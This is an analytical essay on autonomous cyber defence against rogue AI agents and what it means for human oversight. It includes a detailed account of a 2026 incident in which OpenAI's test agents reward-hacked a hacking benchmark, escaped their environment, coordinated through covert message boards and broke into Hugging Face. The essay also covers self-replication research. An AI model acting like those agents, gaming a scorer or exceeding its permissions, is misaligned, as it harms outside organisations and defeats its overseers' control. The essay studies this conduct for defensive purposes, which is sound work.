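# Autonomous AI defence against rogue AI agents and its effect on human oversight

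## The argument that rogue AI would reduce human oversight of defence

Organisations defend their computer networks with software that watches for signs of intrusion and raises alerts, and with people who decide which alerts matter and how to respond. These people usually work in a team called a security operations centre. They may respond with containment, which stops an intrusion from spreading by cutting off a machine, account or program, or with remediation, which removes the cause, for example by patching faulty code. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal. Attackers now use them to break into networks, and defenders use them to detect, investigate and sometimes act against intrusions.

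Some attacking agents might be under nobody's control. If they acted faster than people could review each defensive decision, defenders would have a reason to let their own agents decide, and those defensive agents might eventually become dangerous themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the first part of this argument in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He expects the internet to become like an ecology of attacking and defending agents, in which people may need to release their own agents as "white blood cells".

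Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Rogue agents act faster than people can review the response.
2. Defenders who wait for review lose.
3. Defenders therefore let their own agents act without approval.
4. That authority is hard to take back.
5. The agents that hold it can fail, or can be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims or use means that their developers and operators did not intend.

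The conclusion depends on all five. If operators can easily withdraw an agent's authority, a faulty agent is only a nuisance, because they can switch it off. If the agents are reliable, authority that nobody can withdraw does much less harm.

Worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) were spreading faster than people could respond long before language models existed. The newer problem is adaptation. A conventional worm attacks every machine in the same way, so one patch or one shared signature can stop all its copies at once. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that defenders lose this advantage against an agent that changes its method at each step.

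The third premise is a prediction about institutions, and it depends on what other responses they have ready. A defender that has no rehearsed plan but has an agent that can act in seconds will probably use the agent. Institutions currently have few alternatives prepared. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a response framework, notes that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

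### What makes an agent rogue

RAND has published two definitions of loss of control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as the system responsible. Somani and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A test agent that reaches the open internet but accomplishes nothing there meets Vermeer's definition and arguably not the other. The wider definition is more useful here because only small incidents are on record. A rogue agent is therefore an AI agent acting outside the control and intentions of those who built it or run it,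 whether or not it copies itself.

An AI tool used by a criminal falls outside this definition, however much it does on its own. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it assessed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that agents carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, but the agents were doing what their users wanted. Unlike a rogue agent, such a tool has someone behind it who wants money or secrets, whom a government can deter or the police can arrest, and who can call off the attack.

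In the first hour, it makes little difference to the defender whether criminals or rogue agents are behind an intrusion, because it looks the same either way. The two premises about speed therefore hold or fail for criminals' tools as much as for rogue agents, and pressure to automate can build without rogue agents. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought criminals with agents were the bigger concern. The distinction matters more later, because a criminal campaign can end with an arrest or a payment, and the emergency powers can end with it. With a population of agents that nobody directs, there is no comparable point at which to end those powers, which is one reason to take the fourth premise seriously.

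Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. This is a fair complaint about headlines, but it does not apply to the definition above, which refers only to human control and intention and does not require the software to have a rebellious motive.

### What such agents could do by late 2026

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on the component skills of self-replication and found no credible threat. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families. The models could rent cloud computers and write self-propagating programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

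That finding is now out of date. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had agents break into vulnerable computers and install working copies of themselves. The agents were not told what the vulnerabilities were. The success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run, Qwen 3.6, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, copied itself from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful copy. A Toronto-led group that publishes as cleverhans built a worm that works out how to break into each new machine and uses the machines it has taken over for computing power or to reach more machines. The group ran it on an isolated network with security weaknesses common in corporate networks.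 In April 2026, AISI found that two commercial models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks.

Large models need expensive hardware, which limits where a copy can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic tested whether small models could spread across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps for replication but made mistakes when they combined them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's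 *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). At their historical rate of improvement, small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Agents have also got loose by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and AISI lost control of agents in one of its own cyber tests. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts such events into four types. Agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of test environments. The other two types, full escape (in which an agent keeps itself running beyond anyone's reach) and infiltration from inside an organisation, were still hypothetical when he wrote in October.

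As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it may seem, since few owners monitor their television boxes, and *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind model capabilities. Still, the most likely explanation is that no such population exists. End-to-end replication works on machines that researchers chose for their weaknesses, and the models small enough to hide on cheap devices were still making mistakes in the sequence in October.

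### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in an automated decision come from debates over autonomous weapons. Suppose a defensive agent detects a possible intruder on an employee's laptop and decides to disconnect it. With a human in the loop, the laptop stays connected until somebody approves. With a human on the loop, the agent disconnects it at once, while somebody watches and can stop or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the agent disconnects it and nobody can intervene in time.

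An organisation chart is not enough to show which of these applies. An analyst who approves every request within two seconds is in the loop only on paper, and a supervisor who watches one screen while an agent takes hundreds of actions a minute is out of the loop for most of them. Review that exists on paper but seldom changes what the system does is called nominal oversight. According to the argument about rogue agents, humans would slide from the first position to the third. Nominal oversight could hide much of that change.

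### When there is time for review

A simple timing model gives the first two premises something to be measured against. Start the clock when the intrusion begins. Review before action is affordable when

detection time + review time + action time < attacker's time to its goal.

If the attacker's goal is to reach the next machine, Palisade's figure of 50 minutes per hop gives the defender 50 minutes to stop it. If detection takes 10 minutes, human review 25 and disconnection 5, the defender finishes in 40 minutes, so there is time for human review. If the agent needs only 20 minutes, the defender can stop it only by skipping review, since detection and disconnection together take 15. If the agent needs only 12 minutes, the defender is too slow even without review.

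Removing the person therefore helps only against attackers that take between 15 and 40 minutes in this case. Review does no significant harm when attackers are slower, and removing it doesn't help when they are faster. The third premise therefore doesn't follow from the first, even if the first is true.

In AISI's accident in July 2026, detection took much longer than response. AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs, and their attempts on outside targets failed. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within roughly an hour. Even if human deliberation took up that entire hour, an automatic response would have saved one hour out of about three days, while better detection would have saved far more. AISI is a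 research institute that was watching its own tests, and the proportions could be very different in a bank under attack. Still, the case is evidence against assuming that human decisions are always the main source of delay.

There is also evidence on the other side. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Palo Alto Networks that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as quickly as a year earlier. They also expect agents to pursue thousands of targets at once, which would delay human review even if no single intrusion were fast. An analyst who needs ten minutes per alert and receives forty together will reach the last one after six and a half hours.

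The replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would strain the model differently. It might take days to double in number, so people would have ample time to review any one device. But if it doubled every three days, its population would grow about a thousandfold in a month, and there would be no central point to shut off. The action term would be the hard part, since the infected ovens and television boxes belong to thousands of people who have no security team.

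### When acting without approval is worth the risk

Timing decides whether review is possible. Whether to skip it depends also on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting if it is real, and *C* the cost of acting if the alert is a false positive, meaning that it points at something harmless. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. A defender who wants to minimise expected loss acts without approval when

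*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*). The right-hand side is the certainty that the defender should demand before acting.

The certainty needed to disconnect a laptop is low. If a wrongful disconnection costs $300 in lost work, and an intruder left alone during review would do $30,000 of extra damage, the threshold is 300 / 30,300, or about 1%. An alert with a 5% chance of being real would therefore justify immediate disconnection.

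For a payment system, by contrast, a wrongful shutdown might cost $2 million and a successful theft $20 million. *L* is then $20 million multiplied by the chance that the thief finishes during the review, so a faster attacker makes *L* larger.

| System and attacker | Extra loss from waiting (*L*) | Cost of a wrongful action (*C*) | Certainty needed to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop | $30,000 | $300 | 1% |
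| Payment system, 2.5% chance that the thief finishes during review | $0.5 million | $2 million | 80% |
| Payment system, 30% chance | $6 million | $2 million | 25% |
| Payment system, 90% chance | $18 million | $2 million | 10% |

The sums are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An alert with a 50% chance of being real should go to a person in the second row but trigger an immediate shutdown in the third, although the payment system and the quality of the alert are the same in both. Faster attackers raise *L*, which lowers the certainty a defender should require before shutting the system down. At a threshold of 10%, a defender who acts on borderline alerts shuts down a healthy payment system nine times for every real theft, and on these figures still breaks even. The effect stops only when the attacker is so fast that even an immediate shutdown would come too late, at which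 point *L* falls again.

The rule is sound for one alert with known numbers, but defenders face many alerts and have to estimate the numbers. The estimate of *p* usually comes from the same software that would take the action, and an intruder who learns the threshold can fake an attack to make the defence shut down its own payment system. *C* grows quickly when one error repeats across a fleet, so that $300 for a laptop becomes $3 million for ten thousand of them. Automating the defence also grants standing authority to an agent that may be faulty, and that power is hard to withdraw. *C* should therefore include the harms described in the fourth and fifth premises, which are easily left out because they are the hardest to quantify.

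Defenders can also lower *C* by choosing a smaller action. If the agent can only hold suspicious transfers for half an hour, a mistaken hold costs $50,000, and a hold stops the thief as well as a shutdown would, the threshold drops from 80% to about 9% even for the slow thief in the second row. The agent acts at machine speed, and a person still has half an hour to decide whether the hold should stand.

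## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the computers behind that website. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, so they were rogue agents as defined above, even though OpenAI could have stopped them by ending the test.

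The incident is unusually well documented. The main accounts are Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), OpenAI's technical report from August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models. Its three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents but not OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source on who at the company knew what, and when.

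OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

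Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. METR's team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, with considerable help from AI, and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, this was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers did not want.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI meant to keep the test machines off the internet. Agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store made by JFrog. In May, agents in training runs found that they could leave notes for one another there. One of the first notes read “Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!” By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. This was the first time a person could have acted,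 but OpenAI describes no response.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

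This was a better chance to stop the agents than any that came later. Monitoring had raised an alert, people had investigated it, and they had most of the relevant facts two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Stopping would have delayed a test. OpenAI does not explain the advice. A likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a network scan from ExploitGym could have looked normal.

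The run continued until the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken over the system with administrator rights. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with the known vulnerabilities fixed and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant or know about the message board, which their own responders had seen eight days earlier.

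OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It had treated the takeover as a software vulnerability, and it gave agents with the same goal a patched copy of the software. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was running. On 8 July, agents using that model found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the new board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work in turn.

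Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to extracts reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents spent the first two days outside the company's systems. They took over another organisation's poorly protected test application and used it as a base, and on 10 July they found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset.

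At 04:38 on 11 July, a specially prepared dataset exposed secrets stored on one of Hugging Face's machines. By 16:07 the agents were running their own commands on that machine. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). On 12 July they fetched a private 731-megabyte file from a related benchmark, and early on 13 July they copied some of Hugging Face's source code. Their last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

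The damage was smaller than this access would suggest, though an attacker who wanted to do harm would have had the same opportunity. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with the benchmarks, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Hatagale notes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

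Two summaries of Hugging Face's timeline differ on why nobody at the company intervened sooner. The company uses a language model to sort its security signals. Hatagale writes that the system connected the signals and identified an attack, but did not raise the severity of the alert or page the staff on call. According to the noze summary, the signals were not connected while the attack was under way.

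Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) fits Hatagale's version better. It credits the connected signals with exposing the intrusion, and its repairs include ensuring that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, but it does not state outright that a page failed to go out. Rob T. Lee wrote about the incident for SANS, a security training organisation, and co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. He adds that each early probe was too weak on its own to cross the threshold for escalation.

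The phrase "any day of the week" matters here because the agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday. OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July had also fallen on Saturdays, and the alert that finally led OpenAI to act came on a Sunday.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

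At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. By then the agents had taken full control of a machine underneath their test environment and had read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which an attacker could use to try to stop the tool from detecting an attack. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them.

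On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had used them. This was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

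Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July it found one more version running and shut that down too. OpenAI needed ten days to find all the running models, although it owned them and the computers and had the legal right to switch them off.

### What the defenders left to AI

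At Hugging Face, AI first sorted the signals and then did much of the investigation. The company ran analysis agents over the full log of the intruder's actions to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours, when people would usually have needed days. The intruding agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually found in them, according to noze.

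To investigate the intrusion, Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hatagale and noze name the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. An incident responder has to submit real attack commands and malicious code, so the requests look much like those of an attacker seeking help. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

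Refusals of this kind push defenders towards less restricted models, even defenders who approve of the restrictions. A company under attack cannot wait for a provider to verify its identity, so it turns to a model that no provider can block, and afterwards it keeps one ready. Hugging Face now recommends that others do the same, though it says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Lee gives the same advice and does not consider a procedure for requesting exceptions an adequate fallback.

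The model that a company uses in an emergency may then be the one with the fewest limits, and no outside provider will monitor its use. GLM-5.2 is also the model that completed the whole self-replication sequence in Anthropic's simplified tests. The risk is small while it only reads logs, but would grow if the company later let it act on what it reads. That step would be tempting because the model would already be installed and tested, and would already have information about the network.

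Providers could remove much of this pressure by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models, and Hugging Face was admitted after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme at the company whose models it tried first, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

People still made most of the consequential decisions. Hugging Face's staff fixed the flaws, removed the intruder, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. They also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, Lee writes, because they could not distinguish stray benchmark code from real malware. AI had sped up the analysis of the evidence, but the staff didn't trust it enough to leave those machines running. Whether agents also helped stop the attack is slightly unclear, because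 OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's “security team and agents” with stopping the activity in its first statement on the incident. Hugging Face describes its agents as sorting and analysing, and mentions no agent that cut off a machine or cancelled a credential on its own authority.

### How much time people had

The agents acted at machine speed. On 11 July, their busiest day, they took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. A person who spent a minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 12 days without sleep. Most of those actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so they would have spent much of that time on failed attempts.

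However, nobody needed to review them one at a time, because ending an evaluation or disconnecting a cluster takes one decision. The relevant period for the timing model is the time the defender had between the first sign of trouble and the loss it wanted to prevent.

| Clock starts | Loss to prevent | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June: alert at OpenAI | First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | About two weeks |
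| 5 July: OpenAI finds the takeover of Artifactory | First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | More than five days |
| 11 July, 04:38: first leak from Hugging Face | Other agents receive the leaked credentials, 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07: agents run commands at Hugging Face | Agents gain control of several clusters, 22:43 | 6 hours 36 minutes |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert at OpenAI | Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets, 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

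In the earlier worked example, the defender needed 40 minutes with human review and 15 without it. By those figures, removing human review would have helped only in the third row. There was ample time for review in every other row, especially at OpenAI, where the time is counted from an alert, after detection had already happened.

The 26 minutes are the best argument in this case for letting a machine act alone. It was early on a Saturday morning in Europe, and staff on any plausible on-call rota could not have made a considered decision in time. An automatic rule with authority over only the affected machine could have isolated it and cancelled its credentials. Since this would do little harm if the alarm were false, even weak evidence would justify it. But the rule would have had to detect the first leak within minutes, and there is no sign that Hugging Face's systems did.

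The argument's first premise is that rogue agents act faster than people can review the response. In this intrusion, that was true of single actions but mostly not of the decisions that would have ended it. The intrusion gives little support to the second premise, that defenders who wait for review lose. The agents did obtain private data, but the defenders were not waiting for anyone's approval. On 27 June people completed the review and reached the wrong conclusion. On 11 July, if Hatagale is right, no alert reached anyone who could have started a review.

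These times will probably shrink, because better models should waste fewer attempts. The agents took more than six hours to get from their first command to control of several clusters, and they wasted many attempts along the way. In a passage that Willison quotes, Hugging Face lists three changes compared with human attackers: how many paths an attacker can try, how quickly it replaces the ones that fail, and how much evidence defenders must interpret. The added evidence makes human review take longer, while the number of paths and the speed of replacement leave less time for it.

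### The dispute at Black Hat

In early August, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI presented the incident at Black Hat, a large security conference. They called it a "watershed moment" and argued for autonomous defence, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). Dalton wanted security teams to invest in defensive agents to "scale out the human factor of incident response". He said the attackers' advantage will become unsustainable unless better models help defenders more than attackers.

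Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET drew the opposite lesson from the same talk. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, he wrote that OpenAI's own timeline contradicted the idea that the attack happened at lightning speed. He thought people had failed to control the agents by giving them impossible tasks with unclear limits and letting them set up their own means of communication.

Anscombe is right about what happened at OpenAI. Faster defensive software would not have changed the advice of 27 June or the decision to restart on 7 July. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in its technical report, where it writes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also has a commercial interest in emphasising unprecedented speed instead, because it sells models for cyber defence and because that account reflects better on it than one in which its staff dismissed an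 alert. ESET sells security products too, but Anscombe's explanation does less to promote them.

Dalton's argument is stronger for organisations in Hugging Face's position. The surest way to stop these agents was to end the test, which only OpenAI could do. Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it, and most future victims won't know either. Anscombe accepts this, and writes that criminals will not put limits on their agents, so organisations must prepare for that as well as control their own agents.

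Hugging Face still removed the intruder within two and a half days of the first leak, with people making the decisions. The problem on 11 July was that nobody there knew about the attack. Paging someone would have fixed that without giving any agent the power to act.

Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. If OpenAI were liable for what its agents did, it would have a strong reason to stop a suspicious run early, regardless of how defensive technology developed elsewhere.

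### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

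Under the new rule, staff must show that an alert is harmless before they let a run continue. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule would have required them to show that the alert was harmless, and they should have failed because it was not. The rule also makes financial sense. If a needless pause costs $20,000 in lost computing and waiting costs $2 million in damage when the alert is real, then by the formula given earlier, a 1% chance that the alert is real is enough to justify a pause. On 19 July, responders following the rule would have stopped runs at about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

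OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an earlier page might not have prevented the breach, because an alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks beforehand and they decided it could wait. The duty to pause therefore matters more than the earlier page, and it will be tested when an alert interrupts an expensive training run that people are keen to finish.

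Two further changes are meant to speed up the response. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which would have spared them much of the search in late July. It is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not answer within a short time. In that situation the evaluation would stop without a human decision, but the system would only enforce a time limit, and anybody at OpenAI could restart the evaluation afterwards.

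This complicates the third premise, that defenders will let their own agents act without approval. The incident did create pressure to do so. OpenAI now recommends deeper use of AI in defence, and Hugging Face says that defenders need it to keep pace. But the most concrete transfer of authority to come out of the incident is to a timer rather than an AI agent. The incident doesn't test the fourth premise, that such authority is hard to take back, because neither company is known to have given it to a defensive agent.

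The evidence for the fifth premise, that defensive agents may themselves be misaligned, is indirect. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face is a commercial product. Since July, Hugging Face has been using OpenAI's models to improve its defences. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its consumer products. But a defensive agent would need hacking skills, persistence and wide access to a network, so it would operate in conditions closer to those of the test than to those of a consumer chatbot.

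## Alert overload and human review in security operations centres

In the summer of 2013, the US retailer Target installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye. Thieves got into Target's network on 12 November, according to the Star Tribune's *Target data breach timeline* (2014), and then put card-stealing software on its tills. On 30 November FireEye's system raised alerts at its most urgent level, ATM Marketplace reported. Analysts in Bangalore passed an alarm on to the security operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The thieves stole 40 million card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details.

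FireEye's system could also delete malware automatically on detection. Target's security team had turned that function off, according to two auditors in a Businessweek account cited in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). A security chief at another FireEye customer said this was not unusual. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) explains that most security operations centres avoid any automatic decision that could disrupt the business because security tools raise so many false alarms.

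Target had therefore kept a human in the loop, but it made no difference, and oversight became nominal without anyone choosing that. Leaving the decision to people was cautious, but it could work only if they believed an urgent warning. The breach supports the premise that defenders who wait for review lose, although disbelief was probably a bigger problem than the thieves' speed. It also counts against the premise that authority given to software is hard to take back, since Target's team did so by changing a setting.

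### Why most alerts are false

Disbelief is often justified. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 on a network is malicious, and that a detector flags 99% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. A million events then include 100 malicious ones, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. The share of alerts that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%,

or about 1 in 100. In general, if *b* is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

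Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that the false alarm rate limits the performance of an intrusion detection system. In the paper's example, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, which has little effect. People tend to overlook the base rate of attacks and wrongly expect a detector that catches 99% of them to be right about 99% of the time.

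| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts per million events | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Axelsson assumed a million records a day, one or two intrusions that leave ten records each, and a single security officer, according to lecture slides from UBC (2012). Even with two intrusions and perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000 for half of the alerts to be real.

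A 1% chance that an alert is real is almost exactly the threshold calculated earlier for disconnecting a laptop, and far below any of the thresholds for shutting down a payment system. Target's tills were more like the payment system than the laptop. If FireEye's alerts were usually wrong, switching off automatic deletion was defensible, provided that somebody then read the alerts.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres. Their paper's title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives but that staff still had to look at them. When the researchers asked what this meant, they found that most of these alarms were benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects a pattern that has an innocent explanation. One customer sold a type of folding table whose name is also a database command, so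 every sale set off the alarm for a database attack. The centre could not switch the alarm off because a real attack would match the same pattern.

A better detector would not remove alerts like these, because a reviewer must know what is normal in the organisation to dismiss them, and this knowledge is often not written down. This is the best reason to keep people in the process. In the survey, 18 of the 20 respondents agreed that automated systems could not do the first analysis alone.

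### Ninety-six seconds per alert

Suppose ten analysts in a security operations centre share 3,000 alerts a day, each working an eight-hour shift. Each analyst has 300 alerts to review, which leaves 96 seconds per alert if nobody takes a break or writes a report. At the base rate above, about three of the 300 are real. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, and because intruders try to avoid detection, the real alerts they dismissed might go unnoticed for months.

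A proper check takes much longer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts at a large university took a median of 11.5 minutes, including any interruptions, to close an alert with the help of an AI agent. At that pace, 3,000 alerts would need 72 analysts instead of ten.

Some centres have far more alerts than this. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, the practitioners who received over 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts, who would have less than six seconds for each alert if they reviewed every one. Instead, software combines and filters the alerts first, so it was already determining what happened to most of them before language models arrived.

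The decisions people do make can be hard to check afterwards. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. Their judgement may still be sound, but a supervisor who reads their notes cannot easily tell skill from a habit of closing alerts.

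### How analysts treat an AI's verdict

Adding an AI's opinion to an alert changes how people review the alert. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency is the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as security analysts usually do. Experts are as susceptible as novices, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice or training does not remove the problem.

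The best test on security staff is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, and another saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent with a short explanation. In each queue for the group that saw verdicts, Bono planted two false ones with explanations that fitted the emails. One called a malicious email harmless, and the other called a harmless email malicious.

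Analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. The false "malicious" verdict had little effect. Analysts who saw it wrongly flagged the email 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those judging the same kind of email alone. It was partly reasonable for analysts to trust "harmless" verdicts more, because Bono had told them that these were right 95% of the time and "malicious" ones only 80%. Still, an attacker benefits when analysts accept a false "harmless" verdict.

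Banstola and colleagues observed something similar when six analysts used their agent in daily work, on 108 alerts over about three months. The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, but could not change anything on the network. The analysts reused at least some of its text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. One analyst caught an invented web domain by asking where it had come from. The researchers see this as evidence that the analysts did not trust the agent blindly.

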